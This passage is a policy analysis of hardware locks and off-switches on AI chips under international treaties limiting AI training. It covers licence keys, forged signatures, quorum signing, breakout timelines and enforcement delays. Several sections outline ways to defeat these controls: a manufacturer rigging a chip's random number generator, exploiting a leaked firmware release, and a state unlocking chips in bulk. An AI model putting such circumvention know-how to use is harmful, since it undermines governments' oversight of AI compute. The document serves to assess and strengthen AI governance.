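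Destroying every copy of a licensing key would permanently stop lawful chips, which makes the key a tempting target for an enemy in wartime. If the key only signs commands to disable chips, destroying it would leave the chips running, but the authority could no longer turn them off. Chips that only report have no equivalent master secret, because the verifier checks their reports with public keys, which it can copy freely.

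### When the signature scheme breaks

Someone who finds a way to forge signatures without the private key can sign as the holder of any key that uses the same scheme. Quorum signing doesn't protect against this unless the signers use different schemes, because the forger can imitate all of them.

The consequences of forged signatures depend on what a valid signature makes the chip do. Forged usage licences would let every chip run, which would defeat the lock but deprive no lawful owner of computing. Forged disabling commands could stop every chip that received them. With reporting-only chips, a violator could forge innocent reports, and an enemy could forge a signed record of a training run that never took place. A tamper trigger does not use signatures, so forgery would not affect it. However, chips of all four kinds normally check signatures before accepting firmware, so someone who could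 forge firmware signatures could remove a licence check or distribute an update that ruined the chips.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two American AI companies, announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both are moving their own systems to the newer algorithms by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The announcement shows that widely used cryptography can contain flaws that earlier experts missed. It does not name the affected algorithms, so it is not evidence that anyone can forge a licence, a command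 or a report for any AI chip.

How the companies handled the discovery also matters for a treaty. They told the US government and are keeping their methods secret, which gives defenders time. But if a later discovery did affect a licensing scheme, and one treaty member learned of it first, that member could forge licences for its own chips while its rival's stayed locked, and the rival would have no way of knowing. Petrie's list of possible attackers includes states with secret knowledge of this kind. The rivals would suspect each other, since, as the companies point out, laboratories outside the United States are also doing the research.

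Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum algorithms. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, the episode made agility, the ability to replace an algorithm quickly, the real measure of readiness, more than faith in any one algorithm.

In Petrie's embedded off-switch, the factory wires the key holder's public key into mask ROM, a kind of memory whose contents are part of the circuit pattern. Nobody can later substitute another key, and the chip holds no secret for an attacker to extract. But if the private key leaks or the signature scheme is broken, no update can help, and every chip with the old public key will accept forged licences for as long as the chip works.

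Chips without an off-switch have a similar problem. A contributor to *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a NIST forum discussion, writes that almost every device starts up by running code from ROM and checking it against public keys held in ROM or fuses. In *Q Safe Secure Boot*, Poschmann writes that ROM code can't change after manufacture, which is an obstacle to agility and favours older, better-tested algorithms. D’Onghia and Lioy (2026), in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*, call the move to post-quantum signatures urgent for firmware because it stays in use for a long time and is difficult to update.

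Designers can prepare for a failure before manufacture. They can store several public keys and let the chip revoke one, as Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* describes, but post-quantum keys take up more room. One kind needs 2,592 bytes, compared with 133 for a common older type. At one transistor per bit, a single such key would add about 21,000 transistors to a licence-checking block that otherwise has fewer than 40,000. Designers could save most of that space by storing only a short hash of the key and including the full key in each licence. They can also start with a newer algorithm. According to *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan*, the first samples of OpenTitan, a line of security chips, had a post-quantum signature scheme in their mask ROM.

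Newer algorithms have had less testing, however. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, explains that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, and that anyone can confirm it works by checking that it recovers keys and signs messages of the tester's choosing. Forging usage licences would require the same ability.

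Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block in one chip, some with different signature schemes and some with no cryptography. A block without cryptography shares 10,000 secret bits with the key holder. Each month it selects 50 of them at random and runs only if it receives the correct values. After five years an eavesdropper might have seen half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50. This would take up to 2^25 attempts, or about a year at one per second.

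If a chip mixes several kinds of block, a forger would have to defeat every kind, because a chip with many dead blocks produces useless results. But the mixture adds risk for the owner, because the key holder has to keep a copy of each shared secret, and losing those records would disable the chips even if the signing key was safe.

### Functions hidden at the factory

A dishonest manufacturer could sabotage a lock by making the chips it sells abroad stop on a secret signal, or by making the chips it supplies to its own government ignore the licence check. A treaty member therefore has to worry about its rival's chips as well as its own.

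The random number generator is a good place to hide the second kind of flaw. In Petrie's main design, each block produces a random number and accepts only a licence that contains it, so nobody can reuse an old licence. The number has 128 bits, which makes an accidental repeat almost impossible. The manufacturer could secretly limit the generator to a million values. An owner with 10,000 chips, each with 1,000 blocks renewed twice a day, would receive 20 million licences daily. By the second day the owner would have a saved licence for practically every value and would never need another. The numbers would still look random to anyone who examined only a few hundred.

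Petrie acknowledges that the integrity of such generators is hard to verify and proposes combining several sources of randomness and including some blocks that use a counter instead. Auditors would look for other hidden functions by checking the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and photographing the circuits. Reporting-only chips need the same inspection, because a manufacturer can hide a switch in a chip that officially has none.

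### Sharing the key

Under quorum signing, any k of the n key holders can together license anything, including a forbidden training run. Shutting the chips down takes n − k + 1 refusals, because that leaves only k − 1 holders willing to sign, too few for a valid licence.

If a licence requires k of n keys, each held by a different party, then k parties must collude to license forbidden work and n − k + 1 to stop lawful work. These numbers always add up to n + 1, so raising k by one makes forbidden work harder to license but lawful work easier to stop. Making both harder requires adding parties. Likewise, an outsider would have to steal k keys to license forbidden work or destroy n − k + 1 to stop lawful work.

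Suppose, for illustration, that over the life of a treaty each key has a 5% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being destroyed, and that these events are independent.

| Signatures required | Parties needed to license anything | Parties needed to stop the chips | Chance that thieves get enough keys | Chance that too few keys survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 | 9.75% | 0.25% |
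| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% |

If two rival states are the only key holders, neither possible rule works well. Under 1-of-2, each state can license its own chips, so the lock may stop smugglers but doesn't restrict either state. Under 2-of-2, each state can veto licences for the other's chips.

A mutual veto deters abuse to some extent, because the victim can retaliate. But the state with more chips has more to lose, and timing can favour whoever acts first. If A's licences have 29 days left and B's expire tomorrow, A can refuse to sign B's new licences today and keep its own chips running for four weeks. A treaty could reduce this advantage by requiring all licences to expire on the same date and the two sides to exchange new ones through an intermediary, who would release them only when both sets had arrived.

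If three neutral members are added and three of the five signatures are required, the neutral members decide disputes between A and B. In a dispute over A's chips, A will sign and B will refuse, so the chips keep running if at least two neutral members sign and shut down if at least two refuse. If each neutral member has an independent 10% chance of giving in to pressure from B, the chance that at least two do so is 2.8%. If the chance is 30% each, it is about 22%. Neutral members that all depend on B for trade or defence might give in together, in which case three would be hardly safer than one.

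Together, the three neutral members could also license a run that both rivals opposed, or shut down both countries' chips. A 4-of-5 rule would prevent them from licensing such a run, but one rival and a single neutral member could then stop the other rival's chips.

The two kinds of off-switch have different effects when signers fail to act. If a war or a domestic crisis paralyses three of five licence signers, every chip eventually halts, whereas if a disabling command needs three of five signatures, the same paralysis leaves every chip running. Requiring a quorum for commands is therefore safer for lawful owners but weaker against violators.

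A quorum also depends on the firmware that enforces it. In Petrie's firmware design, the firmware contains the licensing authority's public key, and the chip accepts the firmware because the manufacturer has signed it. The manufacturer, or anyone who stole its signing key, could produce a version that recognised a different authority or none. A cooperative owner could then install that version and run the chip without approval from any of the five signers. A treaty would need to put the firmware signing key under the same quorum as the licences.

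### Products that sellers could disable abroad

In 2022 a remote lock worked against thieves in wartime. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a CNN report by Fylyppov and Lister, says Russian troops emptied a farm equipment dealership in occupied Melitopol and shipped the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where they would not start. DW, the German broadcaster, puts the haul at 27 vehicles from a John Deere dealer and notes that CNN relied on an unnamed local source. The account has some support. When the Ukrainian dealer Agrotek-Invest posted on Facebook about stolen machines, the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad commented that they had been locked remotely. The Washington Times (2022) says the dealership powered the vehicles down.

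The case shows that such a lock can work across a border, but the dealer was disabling its own stolen property, which is closer to stopping smugglers than to coercing a customer. The thieves could still sell the machines for parts, and some experts thought hackers could unlock them. DW reports that critics of John Deere's software restrictions feared the company could disable a vehicle for any reason. It also reports that some American farmers used pirated Ukrainian software to get around the limits on repairs, which suggests that locks that frustrate lawful owners can create a market for tools to remove them.

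Two years later, Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) reported a similar capability at ASML, the Dutch company that makes and sells the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could disable the machines remotely. ASML and its biggest customer for the machines, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, declined to comment, according to the full story on TechCentral. The capability is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, and nobody has reported its use.

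TSMC has bought more of these machines than any other company, at more than €200 million each, and the story reports no public protest from it. TSMC has reason to want the switch, because it would be used against an invader. Its chairman had already told CNN that an invasion would leave its factories "non-operable".

The F-35 fighter dispute of 2025 shows that buyers can react strongly to a switch that may not exist. Rumours spread that the United States could disable the jets it had sold to allies. Fortune (2025) reported on reviews of F-35 purchases in Portugal and Canada, and four days later Fortune (2025) linked the fear of a hidden switch to the Trump administration's stance on the war in Ukraine. The Pentagon's programme office denied that any such switch existed (Breaking Defense, 2025), and Switzerland's defence department said that nobody could block its jets from outside (TWZ, *You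 Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*). As the TWZ headline suggests, exported jets could be hobbled without a switch, because they depend on spare parts that circulate among the countries that fly them.

A more recent case comes closer to pressure on a lawful user. *The F-35's Software Dependencies* (Marinero, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, reports that in October 2026 Ukrainian forces found their Starshield satellite terminals limited to about 160 km/h, which disrupted fast drones. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX developed the system, said that the US military and ultimately the president decided such limits, and later that Ukraine had broken the terms of service. Reports conflicted about who had ordered the restriction. If the account is right, an outside authority limited how a partner could use equipment during a war. However, Starshield needs a constant connection,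 so the case resembles a remote command more than an expiring licence.

ASML's machines and F-35s need so much support that their suppliers could stop them without an off-switch, though more slowly, by withholding that support. TechCentral's sources said that ASML's machines soon stop working without the company's parts. AI chips fail too, but an owner can swap in spares and keep a data centre running for years without the manufacturer's help. A usage licence would therefore give the seller power over the buyer that it doesn't otherwise have, whereas a switch in a fighter jet would mostly let the supplier use its existing power faster.

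### How supporters would limit the damage

Longer licences are the simplest protection. If a licence lasts 90 days instead of seven, a victim of coercion has three months to negotiate, find other chips or move its most important services, but a violator can also keep using its chips for those three months.

Owners could also keep reserve licences. In Petrie's firmware design, a chip can store several licences. One example licence lasts six to twelve days, so a 90-day reserve would take eight to fifteen. Petrie treats this stockpiling as an attack, and suggests that regulators demand proof that old licences have been used before they issue more. A treaty would have to set the permitted reserve as a fixed number.

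Reserves of licences are harder to arrange in the embedded design. The key holder must sign each licence for a random number that the chip has just produced, and the remaining allowance drops to zero whenever the power goes off. A short power cut could therefore leave an entire data centre unusable until the key holder issued new licences. Blocks that use a counter instead would avoid the problem, because the key holder could work out the next numbers and sign licences for them in advance.

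Petrie recommends protecting the key from destruction with encrypted backups in different regions and certified hardware security modules. If a module erases its contents when someone tampers with it, a burglar can't take the key but still destroys that copy, so backups are essential. Backups also give thieves more targets. If each copy has a 5% chance of theft and a 5% chance of destruction, keeping three copies instead of one cuts the chance that a key holder loses the key from 5% to about 0.01%, but raises the chance that a thief gets it from 5% to 14%. With five key holders and a 3-of-5 rule, the chance that thieves collect enough keys rises from 0.12% to 2.3%. Encrypting the backups lowers that risk, unless thieves also get the decryption keys.

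If chip designs were published and every party could also monitor the supply chain, as Petrie and colleagues propose for flexHEG, each state could confirm for itself that the chip follows the agreed quorum rule and contains no second way of stopping it. States would still not know how the key holders would vote in a crisis.

A lock could also give the key holders less control. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring a licence only for certain computations, such as those above a set amount of computing. A hospital's diagnostic software would then keep running even if every key holder refused to sign, and a hostile key holder could hold up only large training runs. The chip would have to distinguish large runs from exempt work reliably, because a violator would try to disguise a large run as many small jobs.

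## Whether a lock still works after a state leaves a treaty

Suppose a government that has joined a treaty limiting AI training holds 100,000 AI chips with off-switches, and then decides to break the limit openly. Its engineers control the chips, the buildings and the power supply, and once the government sends the inspectors home, they no longer have to hide what they do to the hardware. They need the chips for only one training run, which might last three months. The finished model is a file, which no key holder can switch off. Using it takes chips too, but Aarne and Petrie note that a few compromised chips are enough to run or adapt a model in forbidden ways.

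A smuggler can spend much less on defeating each lock than a state that already owns its chips. Petrie's embedded off-switch is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by a covert private project with about $1 billion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) puts the price of an H100 at $30,000, so the project would spend $300 million on 10,000 chips and have at most $70,000 per chip left for defeating the locks. If unlocking a chip costs more than that, the project can't afford to unlock them all. In Petrie's more ambitious case, a state openly tries to unlock 10,000 chips it already owns, and it could spend up to $1 million per chip if it was willing to spend $10 billion.

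The same lock can therefore be adequate in one case and not in the other. O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof only if tampering is beyond the abilities and budget of every relevant attacker, and tamper-resistant if tampering is beyond the budgets of only some. CNAS (2024) likewise distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, which each need different defences, and a breakout is openly adversarial.

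Some off-switches do not work in a breakout. The state can disconnect its chips before anyone sends a disabling command, and a tamper response does not trigger if the state can train the forbidden model without tampering with the hardware. Usage licences, which expire, and rules enforced on the chip itself, such as flexHEG's limit on the size of a training run, can still restrict the state. A rule on the chip is stricter because it blocks the forbidden run from the first day, provided the chip recognises the run. A usage licence that permits any kind of work lets the state start at once and continue until the licence expires.

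### How far existing licences would take a training run

Let each licence last L days, and suppose the key holder issued them at evenly spread times. On the day it stops signing, some chips have nearly L days left, some have almost none, and the average is L/2. The run would take T days with every chip working. If L is no longer than T, all the licences expire by day T, and the share of the run that the chips can complete is:

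L/2 ÷ T = L/(2T)

If L is longer than T, some chips are still working on day T. The working share of the chips falls steadily from 1 on the first day to 1 − T/L on day T. The share of the run completed by then is the average of those two figures:

1 − T/(2L)

The table applies these formulas to a 90-day run.

| Licence length | Average time left per chip | Share done by day 90 | Share done if the state leaves just after renewing every licence |
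|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 4% | 8% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 17% | 33% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 50% | 100% |
| 180 days | 90 days | 75% | 100% |
| 365 days | 182.5 days | 88% | 100% |

The share of the run done by day 90 overstates how well long licences work, because the state can carry on with fewer chips. With yearly licences it would finish on about day 105, only 15 days late. With 180-day licences it would finish on day 180, when the last licence expired. Only licences shorter than 180 days would all expire before the state could finish.

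The last column matters because the state chooses when to leave. If all licences expired on the same date, a state could collect a full set and break out the next morning. Staggered dates would reduce that risk, but they would make coercion easier because one rival could cut off the other first.

Slow decisions can help the state more than long licences do. If the key holders take three weeks to discover the run and agree to stop signing, the state completes 21 of its 90 days with every chip working. Weekly licences then give it another 3.5 days' worth of computing, bringing the total to 27% of the run. A treaty that pairs weekly licences with a committee that meets monthly would lose most of the benefit of short licences.

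Shorter runs are also harder to stop. Ansari notes that developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of performance. If better methods cut the run from 90 days to 30, weekly licences would cover 12% of it and monthly ones 50%. Ansari also reports that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it. On the same chips, that would take less than a day, so even weekly licences could not stop a state from adapting a powerful model it already had.

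Shorter licences limit a breakout more, but they also give the key holder more power over honest owners. If a treaty moved from monthly to weekly licences, a violator denied renewal could keep using its chips for an average of 3.5 days instead of 15. An innocent hospital denied renewal would have the same reduced time to find other computers. Requiring licences only for very large runs would protect the hospital, but not an AI developer whose lawful work needed such runs.

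### Notice of withdrawal

A state may also leave by the treaty's own rules. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of four months, which is shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke chose that length to give members time to respond if a country outside the treaty started to catch up. The calculation assumes that members can't halt one another's AI development. Finke treats a treaty in which members hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure as a more favourable case.

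Four months is also long enough for a 90-day training run, so a departing state willing to break the rules early could finish one with a month to spare if the key holders kept issuing general-purpose licences throughout the notice period. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a stricter draft treaty, requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must place its large chip clusters under approved control or make them permanently inoperable.

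A treaty could provide long licences in normal times and weekly ones for any member that announced its withdrawal. Honest members would then be less exposed to coercion most of the time. The rule would not constrain a state that had stockpiled licences beforehand, and a state planning a breakout would not give notice.

### Reserves and unlocked chips

A reserve adds directly to the time a state has. If each chip has S extra days of stored licences, and S + L is no more than T, the share of the run that the state can complete rises to:

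(S + L/2) ÷ T

With weekly licences and a 30-day reserve, a violator could complete 37% of a 90-day run, compared with 4% without the reserve. A 90-day reserve would give an honest owner three months to deal with coercion, but it would also let a violator finish the whole run on schedule. A treaty therefore has to base the reserve limit on the shortest dangerous run and lower it as training methods improve.

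An owner may also be able to build up a reserve of working time without storing any licence files. Petrie's embedded design deducts from a chip's allowance only when the chip computes, so an owner could request licences at the normal rate and leave the chips idle. To prevent this, the key holder would have to check how much each chip had used, or cap its allowance. The design's sensitivity to power cuts would be an advantage in a breakout, however, because any repair that cut a chip's power would erase its remaining working time.

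The state can also try to remove the locks. Suppose its engineers permanently unlock a fixed number of its 100,000 chips each day, starting on the day it breaks out. The table shows how long the 90-day run would take at different unlocking rates. The rates are illustrative because no public test has measured how fast a state could do this.

| Chips unlocked per day | Weekly licences, no reserve | Weekly licences, 30-day reserve |
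|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 137 days | 112 days |
| 100 | 416 days | 338 days |
| 10 | 3.6 years | 2.9 years |
| None | The run never finishes | The run never finishes |

If the state can unlock 1,000 chips a day, the lock delays the model by about a month and a half. At 100 a day, the delay is nearly 11 months, which could be long enough for other governments to respond. The unlocking rate, which nobody knows, matters far more than whether licences are weekly or monthly.

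*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets the much higher standard that verification and enforcement should make violations require orders of magnitude more resources. For example, they could make a forbidden run take over 100 times as long, so that a 90-day run would take about 25 years. To meet that standard in this example, the lock would have to limit the state to unlocking about one chip every five days.

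Even if nobody defeats the lock, it may only just meet the standard. According to Ansari, in the RAND version of offline licensing, a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal performance instead of halting. With all 100,000 chips at 1%, the work would take about 100 times as long as usual, so unlocking a few hundred would let the state finish faster than the standard allows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that weaker measures can still be useful, especially in combination.

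### Whether a state could unlock chips in bulk

Experts disagree about how well locks would withstand attacks by a state. Ansari sorts attackers into commercial firms, well-funded private groups and states, and accepts that a state's laboratories could defeat the protection on an individual chip, but argues that physically attacking thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a very capable government.

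*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more pessimistic. It assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on defeating controls, and warns against treating a method as impossible for governments just because companies avoid it to save money. The 100,000 chips in the example would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each. If unlocking added $10,000 per chip, the state would pay another $1 billion, which probably wouldn't deter a government that expected a decisive advantage from the model. Ansari's argument is stronger as a claim about time than about cost, since a government can't always speed up the work by spending more when it needs rare equipment and specialists.

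Whether a lock keeps working also depends on its type. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes firmware licensing on current chips as "very unlikely to be secure against state actors". It suggests adding safeguards such as security cameras, but a state leaving the treaty can take the cameras down. Petrie's embedded design puts thousands of separate licence checks in each chip, intended to force an attacker to repeat difficult work many times on every chip without damaging it. This should hinder a state that needs tens of thousands of chips, but there is no working prototype, so confidence in the design rests on analysis alone.

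Locks become easier to break over time. O'Gara and colleagues report that the technology for attacking hardware is becoming more sophisticated and more accessible, while a lock stays as it was when the chip was made. A state can also start researching attacks before it leaves the treaty. A handful of missing chips couldn't train a large model, but would be enough for engineers to study. If the engineers find a reliable way to break the lock, the state can begin unlocking its chips on the day it leaves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that it may be very difficult to design controls that withstand an adversary's highly capable AI systems.

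*Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly concludes that, without a major effort, checks built into the AI chip itself will probably have irreparable design flaws that let owners get around them. It also says that existing mechanisms might turn out to be secure enough, and that a better version might be feasible over a longer period.

### Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining limiter

Nvidia has tried to restrict what customers do with its chips before. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards that the company wanted to sell to gamers. That February, it released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the card's mining speed. Nvidia said that a secure handshake between the driver software, the firmware and the chip would stop anyone from removing the limiter.

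In March 2021 Nvidia released a test driver for developers that mistakenly included internal code which switched off the limiter in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating, and cards accepted them because the driver was genuine Nvidia software. In May Nvidia began selling cards with a revised limiter. Mining programs recovered much of the lost speed within months, and a year later the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the affected cards.

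A usage licence would avoid one of the limiter's weaknesses. The limiter had to recognise mining, so programmers could look for ways to mine without triggering it. Petrie, who mentions the limiter as a comparison, expects firmware licensing to be simpler because the chip doesn't have to tell one kind of work from another. An on-chip rule against large training runs would have the same weakness as the limiter, because the chip would have to recognise those runs.

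The mistaken release is more worrying for a treaty. Petrie warns that if a manufacturer releases one flawed version of its firmware, owners who haven't installed anything newer could exploit the flaw indefinitely. The manufacturer can fix the flaw and tell owners to update, but a state in breakout would refuse. Every signed release over the life of the treaty would therefore have to be free of such flaws. If the manufacturer were in the state that broke out, the government could also order it to sign a release without the lock, so no technical attack would be needed.

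The limiter was a consumer product, and the people trying to break it were miners rather than national laboratories, so its failure is weak evidence about locks built into a chip's circuits. But it shows that a lock can fail for all its owners at once. If that happened, the state would not be limited to unlocking 100 or 1,000 chips a day, because it could install the same file on its whole fleet.

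### Chips that the lock doesn't cover

A state may not need to defeat any locks if it has enough chips without them. The training run in the example needs 9 million chip-days (100,000 chips for 90 days). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI to put the world's existing stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, with 1.12 million attributed to China. If a tenth of those Chinese chips were as fast as an H100 and engineers could connect them for one run, the run would take about 80 days.

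In a breakout, the chips a state has declared are just as dangerous as the older chips it might hide, which are the subject of much of the writing on verification. Inspectors may know the serial number and location of every declared chip, but the state can still use those chips after the inspectors have gone.

Companies could replace old chips with lockable ones, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. At the same price per chip, replacing all 20.2 million existing chips would cost about $600 billion. Waiting for owners to upgrade would be cheaper but slow. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take four years to become sufficiently widespread after companies had developed them.

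Even then, the old chips would still work. According to a study by Luke Emberson and David Owen that Petrie cites, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If every new chip had a lock, the unlocked ones would make up only about 6% of the total after 40 months. Those chips could still do as much computing as when the scheme began, except for any that had broken down. The amount of unlocked computing matters more than its share if a treaty forbids runs above a fixed size.

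Firmware updates could add a weaker lock to some existing chips sooner. Petrie estimates that this could happen within a year if the chips have the right security features, and says governments might compel owners to install the update. For the remaining chips, the draft treaty suggests an option that needs no lock. Members could keep important AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. A state that broke out would then lose those chips however good its engineers were, but it would have to trust the host country while it remained a member.

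Aarne and Petrie argue that enforced rules on chips would prevent a member from leaving a treaty suddenly, but accept that a state able to make its own chips could leave gradually by producing new ones without the controls. Such a state would need 200,000 chips half as fast as an H100 to complete the example run in 90 days. Producing that many could take a long time, and other governments might notice. Aarne and Petrie add that no single state has a complete supply chain for frontier chips, and that a treaty could keep the supply chain divided between states.

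For now, production is concentrated enough to make this plausible. Besides the industry's dependence on ASML's machines, Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory for AI chips. They expect covert factories for frontier chips to remain infeasible in the coming years. But a state that has left the treaty can run its factories openly, and Ansari describes wide disagreement about how far Chinese chipmakers lag behind. Ansari also cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls speed up the rival's own development. Compulsory off-switches on imported chips might have a similar effect by giving a state another reason to build its own.

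Finally, a lock may not stop a state that leaves the treaty if that state designed it. Ansari considers a compromised supply chain a more serious threat from governments than physical attacks on finished chips, because one hidden flaw can affect an entire production run. The US government would be in the best position to exploit this, since American companies design most of the leading AI chips. A lock on an Nvidia chip might seriously delay China but hardly delay the United States.

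Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could design the protective enclosure for the other's chips, which would give the designer a reason to make it strong. They don't recommend doing this for the processor that enforces the rules, because a bloc could hide a flaw there and use it to restrict its rival's chips in unexpected ways.

### Delay and false confidence

The best argument for locks is that they can help without being perfect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes this case for firmware controls that would support export restrictions. It says the controls aren't meant to provide perfect security, but expects unauthorised use to become harder and more expensive as secure chips make up more of the total. The argument is about diverted chips, but part of it also applies to a breakout. If a lock lengthens a run from three months to 14, other governments have 11 more months to respond,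 whereas a reporting-only chip warns them without slowing the run. With a lock, the state also has to pay for a large engineering effort that might fail, and that risk might persuade it to stay in the treaty.

The best argument against relying on locks is that nobody can tell in advance whether they will delay a breakout by 11 months or not at all. A state that had found a way around the lock would keep it secret until the breakout. The other members, believing the lock would hold, might accept fewer inspections, leave old chips in place or allow each other larger fleets. Ansari warns that proposals which ignore determined opponents can create a false sense of security and delay the development of better alternatives.

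Locks can also hold back the state that kept to the treaty. If a state breaks a treaty based on reporting alone, its rival can abandon the limits the same day and start its own run. Aarne and Petrie point out that under enforced rules, the rival's chips might still be locked after the violator had unlocked its own. In the earlier example, if the violator could unlock 1,000 chips a day and its unprepared rival only 100, the rival would finish unlocking 279 days later. The violator might also be able to veto any change to the rules on its rival's chips. Aarne and Petrie think fear of such a one-sided failure could be enough to make key states reject enforced rules.

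Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to compare the two kinds of treaty. If each side values winning an AI race about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and leaving the treaty first gives it no more than a 75% chance of winning, a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe from the race could be enough to keep both sides in. The better treaty is the one that gives the first to leave the smaller advantage. On that basis, they conclude that a treaty based on verification would probably be more stable, as long as its reports are reliable and it deals with the risks that led to it. They make an exception for cases where a very brief violation could bring a decisive advantage or cause a catastrophe, because any response would come too late. Writing in April 2025, they did not find it particularly plausible that a state could do this within hours.

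The danger of locks failing on only one side depends partly on who signs the licences. If each rival had a veto, a violator could keep the other side's chips locked. If neutral members could outvote the violator, they could license those chips as soon as the breakout began. A treaty could also have a neutral state hold emergency licences for each side to release after a breakout, but a thief or a disloyal official could release them early.

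Members could guard against false confidence by planning their inspections, chip limits and emergency responses as if every lock would fail on the first day. Any delay the locks caused would then give them extra time. But they would still be paying for the locks, and accepting the risk of coercion, for a benefit their plans did not rely on.

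## Whether reported violations would be punished in time

A reporting-only chip gives other governments evidence of a forbidden training run but does nothing to slow it. To stop the run, they have to detect it, establish who is responsible, agree on a response and make that response hurt, all before the model is finished:

detection + attribution + decision + effect < time the violator needs

Fred Ikle, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it also fears consequences that outweigh its gains. Much of the technical writing on AI treaties does not address those consequences. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* leaves enforcement out of its scope, and Koopmanschap and Barten assess technical controls but not penalties.

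### The timeline for a 90-day run

Suppose a treaty bans large training runs that members have not approved, and one member secretly starts a 90-day run on 100,000 declared chips. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the run | 1 day (daily reports) | 30 days (monthly reports) | 90 days (reports arrive three months late) |
| Rule out innocent explanations | 7 days | 14 days | 60 days |
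| Agree on a response | 7 days | 30 days | 180 days |
| Make the penalty felt | 7 days | 60 days | 365 days |
| Total | 22 days | 134 days | 695 days |

In the fast case, the penalty takes effect with 68 days of the run left. In the middle case, each step looks reasonable on its own, but the penalty arrives 44 days after the model is finished. Monthly reports count as a 30-day delay because the violator can start the run the day after a report is due. If the state announces its breakout, the first two steps are no longer needed and the middle case takes 90 days, as long as the run itself.

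A treaty that limits only the total size of a run leaves the other members less time to respond. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day. With a limit of 10^26 operations, the run stays legal until day 29, and the other members then have 61 days to respond. Requiring members to declare large runs in advance would remove this delay, because an undeclared run would break the treaty on its first day.

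Members can also make the run take longer. If the treaty allowed each of them only 50,000 chips, the same run would take 180 days, and the middle response would arrive with 46 days to spare.

### What each response could do

The times in this table are rough estimates that assume governments have already decided to act.

| Response | First effect | Effect on the current run | Depends on the violator's foreign suppliers? |
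|---|---|---|---|
| Cut access to foreign cloud services | Hours or days | Removes any rented chips | Yes |
| Stop chip sales and servicing | Months | Little, if the state has spare parts | Yes |
| Impose trade and financial sanctions | Months or years | None directly | No, but it depends on foreign trade |
| Match the violation | Immediately, if chips are ready | None | No |
| Sabotage | Days if prepared, otherwise months | Delays or ruins it | No |
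| Military attack | Hours or days | Can stop it | No |

Cutting cloud access is quick, but it matters only if the violator rents chips abroad. If 30,000 of its 100,000 chips were rented and it lost them on day 30, the run would finish on about day 116 instead of day 90. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found only one that would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

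Ending chip sales to a state mainly affects its next training run and the number of copies of the finished model it can operate. The threat is also weaker if the state is already under export controls, as China is. A treaty might first have to restore some sales so that there is something to withhold. Using the same penalty against the United States would require Taiwan and the Netherlands to cut off a country they rely on for security.

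Sanctions work even more slowly. Roberts (2001) reports in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* that Iklé expected sanctions to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones. The injured party might also decide that other policies mattered more than punishing a violation that had already succeeded.

A rival could match the violation by starting its own run. If it began on day 44 of the middle case, once the evidence was clear, it would finish 44 days behind. Ikle called such measures "restorative". He summarised the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even" (quoted in Roberts), and thought the measures deterred poorly because a cheater who is caught ends up no worse off than before.

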